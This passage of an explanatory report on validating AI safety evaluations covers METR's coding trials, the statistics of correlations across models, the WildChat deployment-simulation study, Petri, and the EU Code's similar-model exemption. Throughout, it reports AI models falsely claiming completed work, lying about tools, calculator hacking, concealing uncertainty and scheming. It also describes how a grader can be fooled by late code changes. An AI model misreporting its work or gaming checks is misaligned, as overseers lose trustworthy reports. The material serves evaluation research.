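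The benchmark and trial results do differ, but the trial is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it looks. The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. With only nine successes, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI nearly tripling the chance of success or cutting it by four-fifths. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin.

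The benchmark and the trial also measure different things. A benchmark question already contains the relevant details, whereas a novice in the trial has to notice what went wrong, ask about it, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand. Trained biologists might benefit more than these novices, and novices might benefit more from later models, so forecasting misuse from a benchmark score also requires evidence about the intended users.

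METR ran a similar experiment with programmers working on their own projects, which is even closer to ordinary use. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes how 16 experienced developers listed real tasks and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The leading models at that time could resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own, so anyone forecasting from the benchmark would probably have expected AI to speed up the work. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

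METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR's update of February 2026 gives the early results:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

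METR considers the later figures unreliable. Many developers no longer want to work without AI, and 30–50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true time saving is likely to be larger. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven away more participants. It believes AI was speeding up developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

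Asking people directly avoids this problem, but their sense of how fast they work can differ from their measured speed. In a METR survey from May 2026, respondents' median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

A study of more than 700 software companies by the Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton has the most realistic setting. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the companies produced 30% more lines of code after introducing AI agents, but the rate at which they closed planned tasks showed no statistically significant change. Code changes took 49% longer to get through review, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often, which fits what METR's maintainers did with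 code that had passed its tests. But the study combines results for all the agents the companies used and gives no benchmark scores for them, so it can't show which benchmark would have predicted these outcomes.

### How many models a correlation needs

When researchers correlate test scores with outcomes across models, the sample size is the number of models. A test with 10,000 questions measures each model more precisely than one with 100, but it still gives only one data point per model.

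The usual way to calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r across n models is to convert it to another scale, add and subtract the margin of error, and convert back:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For 8 models and r = 0.8, z is 1.10 and the margin is 0.88. The limits are 0.22 and 1.98, which convert back to correlations of 0.22 and 0.96, so the test could be almost useless or almost perfect. A developer who measured a correlation of 0.8 would need about 75 models to show that the true correlation is very probably above 0.7.

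The same formula gives approximate intervals for the published results:

| Comparison | Systems | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, Shyalika and colleagues: public and hidden scores, execution | 13 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 |
| Patel, Shyalika and colleagues: public and hidden scores, planning | 20 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.87 |
| Gevers and Daelemans: original benchmark and False Beliefs | 23 | 0.88 | 0.74 to 0.95 |
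| Gevers and Daelemans: revised benchmark and False Beliefs | 23 | 0.35 | −0.07 to 0.67 |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow where the systems are related, because the formula assumes the systems are independent. Models from one family usually share training data and methods. Suppose a researcher tests 24 models, four from each of six families, and finds a correlation of 0.8. Treating all 24 as independent gives an interval of 0.59 to 0.91. If the four models in each family were exact copies, there would be only six independent points, and the interval would be −0.03 to 0.98. Real families fall somewhere between full independence and exact copies.

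In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) allow for this by resampling whole families. They draw families at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the correlation depends on which families were sampled. They had 31 families. The chat developer can't use this method because its five earlier models with known real rates all belong to one family. It would learn more from the size of the error in each forecast than from a correlation across five points.

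### Ruling out general capability

More capable models tend to do better on most tests, so scores on two tests can correlate even if general ability is all the tests have in common. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks on the same topic often ranked the models quite differently. One accuracy score from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, ranked them more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias, so a higher score may mean only that the new model reasons better.

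Apollo's figures show how large this effect can be. Across its 22 models, a published index of general capability had a correlation of 0.816 with the precursor scores and 0.412 with the scheming scores. If general capability were the only link between the two sets of tests, their expected correlation would be the product, 0.816 × 0.412 ≈ 0.34. A correlation of that size between the precursor and scheming scores would therefore be no evidence that the precursor tests detect anything specific to scheming.

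A partial correlation removes the shared part. For a test T, an outcome Y and general capability G, it is

r(T,Y given G) = (r_TY − r_TG × r_YG) / √[(1 − r_TG²)(1 − r_YG²)]

Suppose the precursor and scheming scores had a correlation of 0.60. Controlling for general capability would reduce it to (0.60 − 0.34) / 0.53 ≈ 0.50, so most of the relationship would remain. If the raw correlation were 0.34, the same adjustment would reduce it to zero.

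A developer wants to know whether adding the test's score makes its forecasts more accurate, which psychologists call incremental validity. To check this, the chat developer would first predict each model's real rate of false claims from readily available information, such as the model's general benchmark scores and size. It would then add the pipeline's score as another predictor and see whether the errors shrink. The comparison has to use models from families not used to fit either forecast, because an extra predictor almost always improves the fit to the original data, even if it is pure noise.

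Gevers and Daelemans ran this kind of test. Their basic forecast used model size and scores on three benchmarks covering grammar, mathematics and science. They fitted it on five model families, predicted the models in the sixth, and repeated this until each family had been left out once. Adding commonsense scores to the forecast raised its R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. A negative R² is worse than guessing the average every time, and every version of the forecast had one for the sarcasm task. The gains are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever set of commonsense benchmarks, original or revised, predicted best.

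None of the partial correlations was statistically significant after Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and the three other benchmarks, and corrected for the number of comparisons. The commonsense scores could still add something, since an analysis of 23 models has little information left after allowing for six families and several other measures. Together, the two analyses moderately support using the scores to predict two of the eight tasks and give little support for the rest.

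A test can be accurate and still lack incremental validity, meaning that it adds nothing to the predictions other measures already give. If models make fewer false claims as they become more capable, a general benchmark might forecast the chat developer's problem fairly well. The benchmark would miss a difference between two equally capable models that arose because training rewarded one of them for claiming success. A dedicated evaluation should catch that difference. The strongest easily obtained predictor may also be something other than capability. For deployment simulation, it was the previous model's real rate, which the simulation did not beat on average. The chat developer should therefore record the previous rate and the general benchmark scores next to each new forecast, so that it can compare them once it has enough releases.

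## Moving a validated pipeline to a new system

Suppose the chat developer's pipeline has forecast the rate of false claims well for five models. Relying on it for a sixth assumes that a given score implies the same thing about the new model as it did about the earlier ones. In symbols:

P(outcome | score, new system) = P(outcome | score, earlier systems)

Each side is the probability of a real-world outcome among systems that got a particular score. The new model may score three times as high as the old ones, as long as its real rate is what one would have expected of an earlier model with that score. But this only helps if some earlier models scored near that score. If all five earlier models scored between 0.02% and 0.3%, the developer has no evidence about what a score of 2% implies.

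### How the same score can imply different outcomes

Call a model unacceptable if it makes false claims in more than 0.2% of real replies. Suppose the pipeline passes 90% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones. The developer has validated it on chat models and now wants to use it on models that carry out long tasks with many tools. Imagine 100 models of each kind:

| | Unacceptable models | Unacceptable models that pass | Acceptable models that pass | Share of passing models that are unacceptable |
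|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 10 | 2 | 81 | 2 of 83 (2.4%) |
| Long-task models | 50 | 10 | 45 | 10 of 55 (18%) |

The test is equally accurate for both kinds of model, but a pass is much weaker evidence that a long-task model is acceptable. Long tasks give a model more chances to claim work it did not do, so more long-task models are unacceptable to begin with. The developer therefore needs to know roughly how common unacceptable models are among the new systems, as well as how often the pipeline catches them.

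The test may also be less accurate for the new models, for instance if the developer trained them on the grader's labels. Suppose the pipeline now passes 30 of the 50 unacceptable models (60%), along with 45 acceptable ones. Then 40% of the passing models are unacceptable.

A change of users can affect the outcome without affecting the score. The test requests come from the developer's existing customers, so a model gets the same score whether accountants or schoolchildren will use it.

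In the table's example, scores would still correlate with outcomes among the long-task models. Of the 45 that fail, 40 (89%) are unacceptable, compared with 18% of those that pass. The scores could still help rank long-task models, but the old pass mark offers less protection than it did for chat models.

### What to compare before reusing a pipeline

Nobody has 100 models of each kind, so a developer has to reason from what has changed. Suppose an insurer in Spain wants to build an assistant for its claims staff on the developer's next model. The insurer asks whether it can rely on the pipeline that the developer validated on English-speaking users of the developer's own app.

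| Compare | The insurer's case | How the relation between score and outcome could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New training rewards the model for finishing tasks | The model may claim completion in ways the grader has never had to judge |
| Tools | A claims database and a payment system | The test never gives the model occasion to say "I approved the payment" |
| Users | Claims handlers who upload long, incomplete files | The model has more chances to skip pages and say that it read them |
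| Languages | Spanish | The grader may miss claims that a Spanish reply only implies |
| Safeguards | The insurer's own system prompt and output filter | The score describes a model without them |
| Grader access | The insurer keeps its tool logs private | The grader cannot tell whether the model did the work |

The insurer can settle some of these points before release. Spanish speakers could label 500 test replies, and the developer could compare their labels with the grader's. The developer could also rerun the pipeline with working copies of the claims tools. These checks show whether the pipeline still measures false claims correctly in its own test, but the insurer will need a supervised pilot to find out whether the handlers' requests resemble the test requests.

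The private logs are a harder obstacle because the grader cannot work without them. The insurer would have to run the grader itself or accept that the pipeline doesn't transfer.

### Forecasting current behaviour from old public conversations

OpenAI has tested how deployment simulation performs when the conversations come from different users and a different time. The method normally starts from a developer's private traffic, which outsiders cannot get. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced that traffic with WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users who contributed them had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had agreed to the release of their chats.

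Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random. They had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) write a new final reply to each, and a grader built on GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for 19 categories of misbehaviour. They then compared each model's misbehaviour rates with its rates in real use, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more private conversations per model. The models ran with the same safeguards in both cases, so the experiment mostly isolates the effect of the conversations. An outsider who uses a model through an API may not get those safeguards, and the experiment did not test how much that would change the results.

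For 95% of the predictions, the error was within 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so WildChat helps separate common failures from rare ones. But an elevenfold error is large for a release decision. To allow for it, the chat developer would have to lower its release limit from 0.1% to 0.2% / 11 ≈ 0.018%.

As with the forecasts from private traffic, some of this success only reflects which categories are common in every model. To remove that effect, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category, once by real rate and once by WildChat rate. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 categories, where unrelated rankings would average about zero. For example, swapping the best of five models with the third best and ranking the others correctly gives a correlation of 0.6 and puts 3 of the 10 pairs in the wrong order.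 WildChat rates therefore help identify which models are worse, but they could easily mislead a buyer comparing two particular models.

GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking, a failure specific to that model, in the WildChat conversations. The rate was similar to its real-world rate, even though the original conversations were with much older models.

Williams and colleagues report a smaller version of the experiment, with three of the five models, so the figures in the two documents differ:

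| | Sheahan and Carroll | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Size of errors | 95% of predictions within about 11× | Mean error 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private traffic |
| Comparing models within a category | Mean rank correlation 0.57 | Right about which of two models did better in 63.9% of cases |
| Mean error for misalignment categories, grader sees the model's reasoning | 3.6× | 2.5× |
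| Same, reasoning hidden | 4.0× | 3.1× |

The last two rows matter to outsiders, who can rarely read a model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, and Williams and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. For concealed uncertainty, however, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled. This is unsurprising, because the grader has to compare what the model told the user with what it had privately worked out. Their grader could still see the model's tool calls, so the result does not show that forecasts would be accurate for the insurer with private logs.

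### Where the public conversations failed

Six of the 19 categories relate more to agent work: misrepresenting completed work, promising background tasks, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About 67% of WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, so a model has few occasions to misreport a long piece of work.

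Sheahan and Carroll's figure of 37× is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. All six categories belong to a group of eight misalignment categories for which they give a mean error of 3.6×. An error cannot be smaller than 1×, so if six of the eight had errors of 37× or more, the mean would be at least (6 × 37 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 28×. They call the 37× figure a "raw" error without defining the term, and a few extreme misses may account for most of it. The direction of the difference is better supported, because the six categories also did significantly worse on excess log loss, which allows for chance variation in rare events.

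This part of the study matters most to the chat developer because the developer's question about false claims falls within the six. Someone who saw only the overall result might have concluded that public conversations were a reasonable substitute for private ones here too. The real rates also came from ordinary ChatGPT use, which contains far fewer agent tasks than OpenAI's coding product, so the study doesn't show how large the errors would be for a coding agent.

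Williams and colleagues note that WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of competitors' models, because its conversations came from ChatGPT. Other developers could test whether the method works for their models by making the same comparison with their own traffic.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll applied WildChat to other companies' models but had no real rates to check the results against. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of categories.

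The resulting order closely matched the order of scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models in invented conversations. Across the eleven models with scores on both tests, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. This agreement is surprising because the tests are so different. Petri looks for serious misconduct, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight, while about 3% of the WildChat sample consisted of a single message that only greeted the model.

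One explanation is that a model's behavior in ordinary conversations reflects something general about its safety that also governs how it behaves when the stakes are high. If so, a simple test on public chats could replace a much more elaborate one. Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. Both tests would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about sabotage or deception. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is correct.

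The cautious reading seems safer to act on, since general capability can make unrelated tests agree in this way. The two sets of scores also follow similar trends over time, and steady improvement across releases could produce much of the agreement by itself. A better test would compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's results for oversight subversion alone, among models released at about the same time.

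The choice of judge is another weakness, because an OpenAI model may favour replies that follow OpenAI's policies. Repeating the exercise with o3 as the judge reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the model names for some points on the Petri chart from release dates.

### Arguing by analogy in a safety case

A developer that cannot run an experiment like OpenAI's can still argue that its new system resembles an old one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call this analogical reasoning and describe its use in safety cases. Their example is a new diagnostic assistant with the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer concludes that the new assistant is also safe.

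A comparative argument, by contrast, measures the new system against a baseline. It might show, with 95% confidence, that the system misclassifies no more cases than human staff do. An analogy doesn't need such measurements, so it is useful early on, when a developer has little data. But Lee and colleagues want anyone using one to justify the similarity carefully and show that differences in scope or data don't bias the comparison. They warn that analogies become weaker as the systems differ more in architecture or context.

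To carry an evaluation method over by analogy, a developer needs evidence that the method's results matched outcomes for the old system, and records can supply that. The new system must also share whatever made them match, which is seldom clear from the records. The WildChat experiment shows how easy it is to guess wrong about this. Its forecasts held up fairly well for ordinary conversation and did worst on behaviour connected with tools. The more obvious weakness seemed to be the age of the conversations, since people now use chat models quite differently from how they did in 2023.

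The hospital example has the same weakness. An interface can determine which parts of a patient's record reach the model and whether a doctor notices a warning, so changing only the interface may still change the outcome a good deal. Lee and colleagues themselves emphasise that tool interfaces and the way people work strongly affect a model's behaviour. The hospital could test the analogy with little effort by running a few hundred past cases through both interfaces and comparing the results.

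Many published arguments leave out what a reader needs to judge how similar two systems are. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that "no worse than the baseline" claims often omitted how well the baseline itself had been assured, or what difference would be too large. The EU Code's test for similar models raises the same question about its reference model. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in real use, which would reveal a bad analogy. Lee and colleagues' template therefore requires authors to name the comparison system, the thresholds, and the changes that would call for re-validation.

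### When employers may borrow a validated test

Employers often rely on hiring tests that others have validated. A firm that hires ten warehouse clerks a year would need many years to learn whether a test predicts good work. Similarly, an AI developer with five models cannot learn much from correlations across them.

Under the US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the firm may rely on another organisation's study if it meets three conditions, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) lists as validity evidence, job similarity and fairness evidence. The study must clearly demonstrate that the test is valid. An analysis of the jobs must also show that people in both "perform substantially the same major work behaviors" (FindLaw).

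Jobs are judged similar by what people do in them, so a shared job title would not be enough. The insurer would similarly list what its assistant will do and how often, then compare that with the same list for the developer's app. Both assistants read documents and check figures. But if approving payments takes up a third of the insurer's use and never occurs in the app, the two "jobs" are not substantially the same, even if the products look similar.

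The Guidelines also bar an employer from relying on a borrowed study if other variables are likely to affect validity significantly. The employer must then conduct its own study or follow the separate rules for tests without validation. Similarly, one study can cover all the sites of a large organisation unless such variables differ between them. A long list of trivial differences therefore doesn't rule out borrowing a study.

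For AI, these rules would need an added condition, that the new model resembles the ones already validated. With hiring tests, similarity between test-takers can largely be taken for granted, because applicants at another warehouse are still people, with broadly similar ways of answering questions and doing the work. A new model may be of a kind that nobody has tested before, so the insurer would have to show that both the model and the work resemble those in the original validation.

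The Guidelines' legal future is in doubt. On 16 October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw their interpretive parts, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Those parts probably include the guidance on validation, and they still apply to private employers until the rule takes effect. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines require far more validation than civil rights law does, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*. This legal dispute over what employers must prove doesn't affect whether job similarity is a sensible condition for borrowing a test.

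### Ariane 5 and the untested range

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows how a component with a good record can fail in new conditions. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, behaved normally for 36 seconds, until both of its inertial reference systems, which measure position and movement, failed. About 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. Much of the inertial reference systems' software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

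The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single number-format conversion. The software converted a value related to horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the unit running the software shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and failed for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

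Engineers had known that conversions of this kind could fail. They had protected four of the seven variables at risk but left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true on Ariane 4's flight path. The calculation that failed was used to align the unit before lift-off. It was not needed in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an old Ariane 4 requirement.

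Testing the units on Ariane 5's flight path could have exposed the fault, but the project partners had left that path out of the units' specification, and nobody ran such a test. After the accident, investigators ran the software with data from the flight and reproduced the failure.

Evaluation pipelines contain similar hidden limits. Suppose the chat developer's grader accepts the claim "all tests pass" whenever the log contains a successful test run. This works for tasks under ten minutes because the model rarely changes the code after testing it. A model that works for six hours may run the tests in the second hour, rewrite half the code in the fifth, and then report that everything passes. The grader would still accept the claim. A backup grader that followed the same rule wouldn't help, just as the rocket's second unit didn't.

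The pipeline's failure would also be much harder to notice than the rocket's, because a grader working outside its range still returns a percentage, in this case a reassuringly low one. The developer can make the pipeline flag any run that falls outside its context of use or the range of earlier scores. People can then label a sample of replies from the flagged run by hand before anyone relies on the result.

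## Arguing from benchmark scores that a new model is as safe as an assessed one

A developer who transfers a validated pipeline still has to run it on the new system. With a similarity argument, the developer can avoid most of that work by applying the verdict on an earlier model to the new one, based mainly on scores on a few inexpensive benchmarks.

The EU Code of Practice sets out its version of this argument in an appendix on "similarly safe or safer models". A typical user might be a developer that has completed the Code's full risk assessment for its flagship model and wants to use the flagship as the reference model for a smaller, cheaper model it trained later.

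### The conditions in Appendix 2

The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time. Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The small model might therefore qualify on the first risk but not on cyberattacks.

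Under the Code, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, a "safe reference model" has to meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has completed the full assessment with acceptable risks, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, has received its Model Report.
- The developer has enough insight into its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the developer has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters.
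- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Models that never went through the Code's assessment can meet the first condition because of its date. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chapter's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. All three meet the condition on date alone.

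The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, its scores are all lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
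- There is no known difference in architecture, abilities, propensities (what a model tends to do), access to tools and resources, or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. There are also no other reasonable grounds to think it is greater.

When judging the scores and the known differences, the developer also has to include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference.

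METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, which is a developer's written plan for managing such risks. The template shows how a developer might apply the test. It repeats the Code's conditions almost word for word but adds differences in deployment to the list of disqualifying changes. The addition is sensible because the same model can be riskier with different users.

A later version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), quotes Commission guidelines on what counts as a new model. Under them, anything a provider later develops from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, belongs to the same model's lifecycle. A retrained version of the flagship would therefore normally call for an update to the flagship's own assessment. In comparisons between models, however, the Code's glossary defines "model" as a single version. The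 developer should specify the exact version of each model it compared, including tools and safeguards, because a small model with filters may look safer than a flagship without them.

### What passing exempts a developer from

| Duty under the Code | Effect of passing |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | Not required for the risk in question |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for the risk in question |
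| An updated Model Report at least every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Not required if the model passes for every risk the developer identified |
| A published summary of the Model Report | Not required |
| A published summary of the developer's safety framework | Not required if all of its models pass |

The developer still has to monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report. The report has to explain how both models met their conditions and why no external evaluator took part. The AI Office doesn't have to approve this reasoning before release. It normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but in some cases up to 15 business days later.

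METR's template also allows lighter evaluations by the developer's own staff. The Code mentions "reductions" in general terms, but its explicit exemptions don't include internal evaluation, so a developer that cuts back its internal tests is relying on a generous reading of the Code.

A reference model can lose that status, for example when a serious incident gives grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or to do everything it skipped for the newer model. During that time, people may keep using the newer model even though the main argument for its safety no longer holds. But the developer can't simply wait, because an incident that disqualifies the reference model is often evidence against a similar model too. Signatories also commit to restricting or withdrawing a model if necessary to keep its risks acceptable.

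### Use and guidance

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often developers use the test, because developers don't have to publish a summary for a model that passes. METR's template doesn't show this either, since METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and does not present it as state of the art.

The test may be most useful to developers some way behind the leaders. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs had drafted the chapter for the few most advanced models, and they warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds. A developer whose new model exceeds the threshold but is no more capable than the best models of mid-2025 could use the appendix to avoid much of the burden.

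The Code doesn't define "negligible", "light-weight" or "material". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives detailed guidance, but on the commitment about who within a company is responsible for risk. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office met in July 2026 to discuss how information from real use could complement tests before release.

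These undefined terms matter more now that the Commission can enforce the underlying law. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes these powers but argues that compliance still depends partly on criteria the providers set themselves, and that providers don't have to disclose that they made these choices. This criticism applies only partly here, because a developer has to justify its similarity claim to the AI Office, but the public may never learn which benchmarks or margin the developer chose.

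### How many items the comparison needs

Suppose the developer compares the two models on a 200-item cyber benchmark. The flagship solves 60% and the small model 58%, so the small model seems to pass. However, the 200 items are only a sample of the tasks an attacker might need help with, and the small model could outscore the flagship on another sample.

If the two results are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the small model's true excess over the flagship is

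(p_new − p_ref) + 1.645 × √{[p_new(1 − p_new) + p_ref(1 − p_ref)] / n}

With 200 items and scores of 0.58 for the small model and 0.60 for the other, this gives −0.02 + 1.645 × 0.049 ≈ 0.06. The small model could therefore plausibly be 6 points better, even though it scored 2 points lower.

Medical researchers have a similar problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin they chose in advance. For a dangerous ability the direction is reversed, and the developer has to rule out that the new model is *better* by more than the margin. If the margin is 2 points and the small model again scores 2 points lower, the sampling error must not exceed 4 points. The developer therefore needs

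n = (1.645 / 0.04)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 820 items for each model

Even this is optimistic, because a new sample might not show the same 2-point difference. For an 80% chance of ruling out the excess, the developer needs about 1,870 items if the small model is truly 2 points less capable, and about 7,400 if the models are exactly equal.

Giving both models the same items can reduce these numbers a great deal. Suppose that both models solve 100 of the 200 items, neither solves 64, only the flagship solves 20, and only the small model solves 16. The scores are still 60% and 58%, but now only the 36 items on which the models disagree contribute to the sampling error. If b is the share that only the new model solves and c the share that only the reference solves, the standard error of the difference is

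√{[b + c − (b − c)²] / n}

This is 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for independent samples. The upper bound falls from about 6 points to 2.9, and about 300 items would be enough to rule out a 2-point excess.

Pairing helps more when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 48% of items and pairing would not help. Models from the same developer usually agree more often than that, so the developer should keep the reference model's result for every item as well as its total score.

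### How the margin decides the result

The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" allows two readings. A developer could take it to permit any excess that isn't statistically significant. On 200 independent items per model, the small model could then score 67% against the flagship's 60% and still pass. On 50 items it could score 74%, so the developer would benefit from running a smaller test. On the stricter reading, the developer has to show that any true excess is below a small margin, which is harder when the scores are more uncertain. This reading fits better with the Code's requirement that the safety margin allow for measurement error.

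Allowing no margin would also be a problem, because a new model exactly equal to the assessed one would almost always fail. It would have roughly a 50% chance of scoring no higher on any given benchmark, so its chance of doing so on all of five independent benchmarks would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Ties would raise that chance slightly.

The table shows what happens when the developer allows the new model to score up to a given number of points above the reference model on each of five benchmarks. Each benchmark has 200 independent items per model, and the reference model's true success rate is 60%.

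| Tolerated excess in the observed score | Chance that an equal model passes all five | Chance that a model truly 5 points better on each passes all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 points | 12% | 0.1% |
| 5 points | 43% | 3% |
| 8 points | 77% | 21% |
| 10 points | 90% | 44% |

With 200 items, no tolerance works well. A tolerance of 2 points rejects most equally capable models, while a tolerance of 10 passes nearly half of the clearly more capable ones. With 2,000 items per benchmark, a tolerance of 3 points would pass 87% of equally capable models and almost none of the more capable ones. Using more items, or paired items, is therefore a better remedy than loosening the tolerance.

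Selecting benchmarks after seeing the scores can matter as much as the margin. With no margin, a new model exactly equal to the assessed one will score no higher on at least five out of ten benchmarks about 62% of the time, so a developer that ran all ten and reported only five could usually claim a pass. The Code requires scores to be no higher on all relevant benchmarks, but the developer decides which ones are relevant. The developer can protect itself from suspicion by recording the benchmarks, number of items and margin before running anything.

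This arithmetic doesn't show whether a 2-point difference in score is a small difference in risk. METR notes in its template that benchmark scores don't clearly map to the capacity for real-world harm. A developer could get some guidance from models that have already been fully assessed. If two of them differ by 3 points on the cyber benchmark, and extensive expert testing found no difference in what attackers could do with them, there is some support for a 3-point margin. The developer would need similar evidence before dismissing a gain in ability as minor.

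### Why equal scores may not mean equal risk

Lightweight benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, but some risks depend more on what it tends to do. For example, Williams and colleagues found that lying about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which a coding benchmark would not have revealed.

A less capable model can even be riskier. It may be easier to talk out of a refusal, or it may misunderstand an instruction and delete the wrong files. Low scores are more reassuring about misuse that involves difficult tasks, because an attacker gains little from a model that can't do them.

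The Code addresses this with its condition on known differences, which covers propensities and safeguards. The benchmark runs must also follow the Code's general evaluation rules, which call for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, so a developer that follows them will know more about its model than a few scores. But only a difference someone has noticed can disqualify the model, and passing removes the external evaluators who might have noticed it. The developer could reduce this weakness by running both models on the same real conversations, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and comparing how often each misbehaves.

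A benchmark may also miss the skill that matters. METR's template suggests two cyber benchmarks, one on general cybersecurity tasks and one on exploiting weaknesses in web applications. Two models could do equally well on these self-contained tasks even if only one can keep track of a break-in that lasts for days. The problem is worse when both models score near 100%, because the benchmark then cannot show that one is better.

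One argument for the test is that models' abilities tend to rise and fall together. This makes it hard to show that a safety benchmark measures anything specific, but it also means that a small model that scores lower than the assessed model on everything is unlikely to be much better at one untested skill. The inference is weaker if the developer trained the small model specially for programming or security work. That training would be a known difference, so the developer would have to explain why it doesn't raise the risk. The Code also requires the benchmark to be state of the art, and a saturated one is unlikely to qualify.

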